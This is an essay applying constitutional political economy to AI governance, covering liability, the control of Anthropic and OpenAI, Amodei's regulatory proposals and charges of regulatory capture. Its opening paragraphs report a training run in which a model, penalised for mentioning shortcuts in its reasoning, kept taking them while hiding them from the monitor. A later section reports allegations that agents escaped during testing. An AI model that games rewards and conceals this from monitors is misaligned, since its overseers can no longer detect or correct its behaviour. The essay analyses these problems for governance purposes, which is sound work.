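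Penalties during training can have the opposite of their intended effect. In a small training run, Google applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what a model wrote in its reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By the end of the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty was probably the cause, because in a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

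This differs from crowding out in people, because there is no sign that the penalty weakened a good motive. Instead, the model learned to stop leaving evidence. In the condition for deterring collusion, concealment lowers p. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught about 89 per cent of them at the start of the run and 64 per cent at the end. The penalty would have to be about 40 per cent larger to deter the same shortcut, and a larger penalty gives the model more reason to conceal. The program in the simulated markets avoided this problem by monitoring output, which the firms could not hide.

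Character training and outside rules are most likely to conflict when a company uses the same monitor for both. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using an institution's warnings and fines as feedback for training agents. This might teach agents to compete fairly, or it might teach them what the institution looks for. The institution's records would look the same in either case. To find out which the agents learned, a company needs a way of monitoring them that was never used in their training.

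## Rules for the companies that build AI and for their regulators

A company can monitor its agents with a system that it never used in training and still ignore what the monitor finds, especially if fixing the problem would delay a product and rivals will not wait. Brennan and Buchanan's method is to assume that the company's leaders care only about their own interests, and to ask what would make them act safely anyway. Symmetry requires the same assumption about the officials who regulate the company.

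### Goodwill and incentives

Liability would be enough if companies could pay for all the harm they caused. Suppose a company has $200 billion to lose, and $3 billion of precautions would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precautions save society $10 billion on average, but they save the company only $2 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. A self-interested company will therefore not take them. Liability works better for accidents that the company can pay for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants regulation as well as liability, and says that obeying regulations should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on this and agrees.

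Fines have to be large to deter violations. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so the fine would not deter it from a violation worth $2 million, even if detection were certain.

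A lawsuit can threaten more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

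Employees of AI companies are often the first to know that a model is dangerous. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. An employee who says so publicly may lose a job and valuable shares. California's law forbids large AI developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks. This makes speaking up less risky, but employees still gain nothing by it, so the law still depends on their having a little virtue.

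Voluntary commitments require more virtue. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House to "self-police", but a company that expects to gain by breaking such a promise has little reason to keep it. Goodwill can create incentives, though. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". It economises on virtue in Robertson's sense, because the scruples of a few thousand engineers put commercial pressure on firms that may have no scruples themselves. But it works only for practices that recruits care about and can observe, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in.

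### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body that is supposed to put the company's mission before profit. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees had no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business.

Anthropic changed its structure as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while the trust elects most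 of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The trust appoints most of them | The Foundation |
| Who can remove those directors | The trust, for the seats it fills | The Foundation |
| Who chooses the overseers | Existing trustees | Existing Foundation directors |
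| Who can overrule the overseers or change their powers | The founders and employees together | The Foundation's own board, within conditions set by state attorneys general |

The trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than it protects it from the founders. This may be the right arrangement if the founders are as public-spirited as they say. But if they are ordinary people with very large shareholdings, the trust can resist them only as long as the employees, who also own shares, refuse to help them.

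The OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI, has its own conflict of interest. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of stock lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26 per cent stake. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year. If a safety delay reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about 40 times what it gave away in 2025.

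The Foundation and the company also share most of their directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who are not on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026 because an agreement with California required one more separate director within a year. That agreement is the strongest part of the arrangement, since somebody outside the company can enforce it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists other concessions, including a commitment that OpenAI would prioritise safety. Unlike the number of separate directors, which anyone can check, that commitment is so vague that a breach will be hard to prove.

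Formal power over directors may have little effect without the support of the staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees, many of whom hoped to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Weingast's theory explains how people can defend a constitution by refusing to cooperate with a ruler who breaks it, but here employees used the same power against the people whom the rules had put in charge.

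### Amodei's proposals, one by one

Amodei published his outline for a federal law on 30 November 2026. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei does not present them as constitutional political economy, but they would govern many later decisions, so it is fair to ask how each would work among knaves.

Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. A self-interested company would write the mildest assessment it could defend. Requiring one would still help a little, because employees and courts could later compare it with what the company knew. A self-interested regulator would check that every document arrived on time, which is easy and protects it from blame, but might not read them closely. A company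 that does not look for incidents has none to disclose, so the law would also need to require monitoring.

**Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Whether testers report honestly depends heavily on who picks and pays them. Suppose a testing firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. If an honest but harsh report this year would lose it the contract, that report would cost it $45 million in fees over the next nine years. A rule that payment must not depend on the result does not remove this threat, because the developer can pay in full and hire somebody else next time. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors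 reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Government testers may find fault to justify a bigger budget, or find none because they hope to work for the developer.

**Evaluators inside companies.** Outsiders would get roughly the access that employees have. Amodei had already committed Anthropic to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comparing it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A self-interested company can more easily delete a document before sending it to a regulator than hide a habit from someone who attends its meetings, so it would try instead to befriend the evaluators or offer them jobs. A law could reduce this danger by requiring evaluators to rotate between companies and barring them from working for a company they had recently evaluated. Making the scheme compulsory also matters, because evaluators whom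 a company has invited know that it can stop inviting them.

**A power to block training or release** would let the government stop a model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Self-interest could make an official too strict or too lenient. Suppose a model would do 100 units of good if it is safe and 900 of harm if it is not. The official should block it if the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. If he expects full blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the credit for the benefits, he will block it at anything above about 1 per cent. If he hopes for a job in the industry and cares about only a third of the harm, he will allow it at anything up to 25 per cent. Published reasons and a right of appeal make it harder to block a company out of spite. They do less to restrain an official who is too lenient, because the people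 he endangers may never learn of a decision they could appeal against. Lifland accepts that such decisions will involve contested judgements, but still prefers this power to letting companies weigh the risks of their own activities.

Amodei wants a company that has built a significantly more capable model to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop later ones. He thinks it would be dangerous for AI systems to build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Officials can check a date more easily than they can judge a danger, so the rule leaves them little discretion except in deciding what "significantly" means. If it meant a 10 per cent gain over the previous model, a self-interested company could improve its models by 9 per cent at a time and never wait, although eight such steps would almost double their ability. Measuring each gain from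 the last model that served the full wait would close this loophole. Evaluators inside the company would still have to check that nobody was using the new model for development before the wait ended.

Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and an official could use that discretion to favour one company over another. A general rule that applied any extension to every company at once would reduce the official's ability to sell such favours.

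Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait would cover every small improvement.

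Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that the six-week delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, but the rise does not suggest that investors expected the promises to cost much.

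### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture". The phrase means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it, and one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

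Public choice theory partly supports this charge. In his 2026 essay for Econlib, Michael Munger explains that small organised groups often win favourable rules because each group gains a lot from them, while the millions of people who bear the cost each lose too little to organise. Munger does not mention AI, but a handful of AI companies with lobbyists in Washington fit his description, and most of their users will never read a draft bill. Some people who distrust Sacks's allies agree with Sacks about this danger. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations.

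Legislators can deal with much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small firms. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, would impose duties that rise with the size of the developer, and one of its sponsors says it focuses only on the handful of companies at the frontier, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Sacks's objection is much weaker against such a law. But exemptions also carry a risk, because users can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

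A company can also capture regulation by making the rules too weak to constrain it. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators who tested them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicted that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's.

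The government would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the views of officials or evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. A critic whom Hashim quotes complains that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The government would already have had to prove a grave risk, so the court could not have ignored that harm altogether. Even so, the instruction leaves out the good that officials can do by stepping in, which is also a flaw in assuming that every official is a knave.

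Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. This fear is reasonable, and Brennan and Buchanan would sympathise with it. But Anthropic designed strong protection against knavish officials and weak protection against knavish companies. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of its published proposals into legislative language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after a backlash from safety advocates, the company said it would revise the bill.

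Amodei's November outline is harder to explain as capture. It calls for licensed testers, lets states go further in most areas and keeps companies fully liable, all of which would be expensive for Anthropic, though it might hurt rivals more. A better test than Amodei's sincerity is whether each provision would be worth having if his worst enemy had proposed it, since a sincere person can propose a rule that happens to enrich him. By that test the evaluators and the waiting period do fairly well, and the October draft's self-certified auditors do badly. The same test applies to Sacks. He is a venture capitalist, and his profession gains when start-ups face lighter rules, but his point about fixed costs is correct whatever his reasons for making it.

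### Slowing down if others do

Sacks raised another objection in September, when he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents the question as exposing a bluff. A company acting alone needs no permission, but it may lose customers and staff to rivals who carry on. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will accept evaluators by itself but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Agreeing with rivals to slow down also carries legal risk. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law can restrict such agreements.

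In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This looks like conditional cooperation, a willingness to slow down if others do too, since people who wanted their own employer to slow down regardless would not need international tools. Signing a letter takes little sacrifice, so it does not show how much pay the signatories would give up. But each company can learn from the letter that many people at its rivals would support a joint slowdown.

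The companies' leaders behaved similarly in September. When Amodei promised to admit evaluators, Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same" (reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Such pledges are fragile when each company needs all the others to keep theirs. Suppose there are five companies, and each thinks any other is 90 per cent likely to comply. The chance that all four others will comply is only 66 per cent. If trustworthy evaluators raised the figure for each company to 98 per cent, the chance that all four would comply would rise to 92 per cent.

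Self-interested companies might also accept a binding limit if they were uncertain enough about who would lead. Suppose there are two companies. If they race, the leader gets 100 and the follower nothing, and the risk of disaster lowers each company's expected payoff by 30. Under a speed limit, the leader gets 60 and the follower 40, and the risk lowers each expected payoff by only 10. A company with an even chance of leading expects 20 from racing and 40 from the limit, so it will vote for the limit. It will refuse only if it puts its chance of leading above 75 per cent.

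The companies can have some idea of who will win and still agree to limits, but they need to judge their chances realistically. If each is 80 per cent sure that it will lead, both will refuse limits, although they cannot both be right. Founders who have staked their careers on winning are probably prone to this mistake. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits, which is consistent with neither feeling sure of leading, but also with fear or a wish for good publicity.

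Buchanan usually thickens the veil of uncertainty by delaying the rule, so that nobody knows who will be ahead when it takes effect. Delay is hard to use with AI. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, thinks AI might be able to build its own successors without human help as early as next year. A limit that began in 2030 might win wide agreement but come too late. A compromise would be to set a general rule now and apply it to each company starting with the model after its next one.

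### Rules without the citizens' consent

An agreement among AI companies would still leave out nearly everyone it affects. Allison Stanger, an American political scientist, makes this complaint about the rules that companies already set. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), she argues that a few firms train the models, own the computers and decide who may use them and on what terms. Users have no vote, and they find it hard to leave because switching to a competitor means losing the history that makes a system useful to them. Buchanan thought that easy exit could largely substitute for consent, so on his view, too, the difficulty of leaving is a serious defect. Stanger overstates the problem when she says that users have no exit at all, since anybody can open an account with a rival and start again.

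She gives the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model only to about 50 vetted partners. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one firm decided it alone. The government's response was no more open. In June President Trump set up a voluntary scheme that gives officials up to 30 days of early access to some models, but the tests that decide which models qualify are secret.

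Stanger also does not think that an industry-funded standards body, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July, would solve the problem. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Facebook's fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. The same worry applies to Anthropic's trust, although the trust has more power than Facebook's board because it elects directors.

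Stanger would have civil society write the rules instead. Public libraries and similar bodies would each run a small AI system under a local board, and the system would shut down after a fixed term unless the board renewed it. Users could move their data elsewhere. The expiry date is a good safeguard because it forces a self-interested board to ask for renewal. Stanger rules out universities as founders because they depend on AI companies for computing power and money. But she suggests that philanthropy could provide the $1 billion to $1.5 billion needed for the first three years, and much of the money available on that scale comes from technology fortunes, so her founders might end up similarly dependent.

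Her evidence that citizens can help write such rules is more encouraging. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 people for an online discussion of how platforms should deal with fraudulent advertisements containing faked video. Support for forcing platforms to reveal their algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the drawbacks, while nearly nine in ten backed compulsory labels for AI-generated content. The government then passed a law that reflected their concerns. A similar panel could consider how long a waiting period should last or who should pay the testers. Its members would probably be as self-interested as anyone else, but few would own an AI company or expect a job in one.
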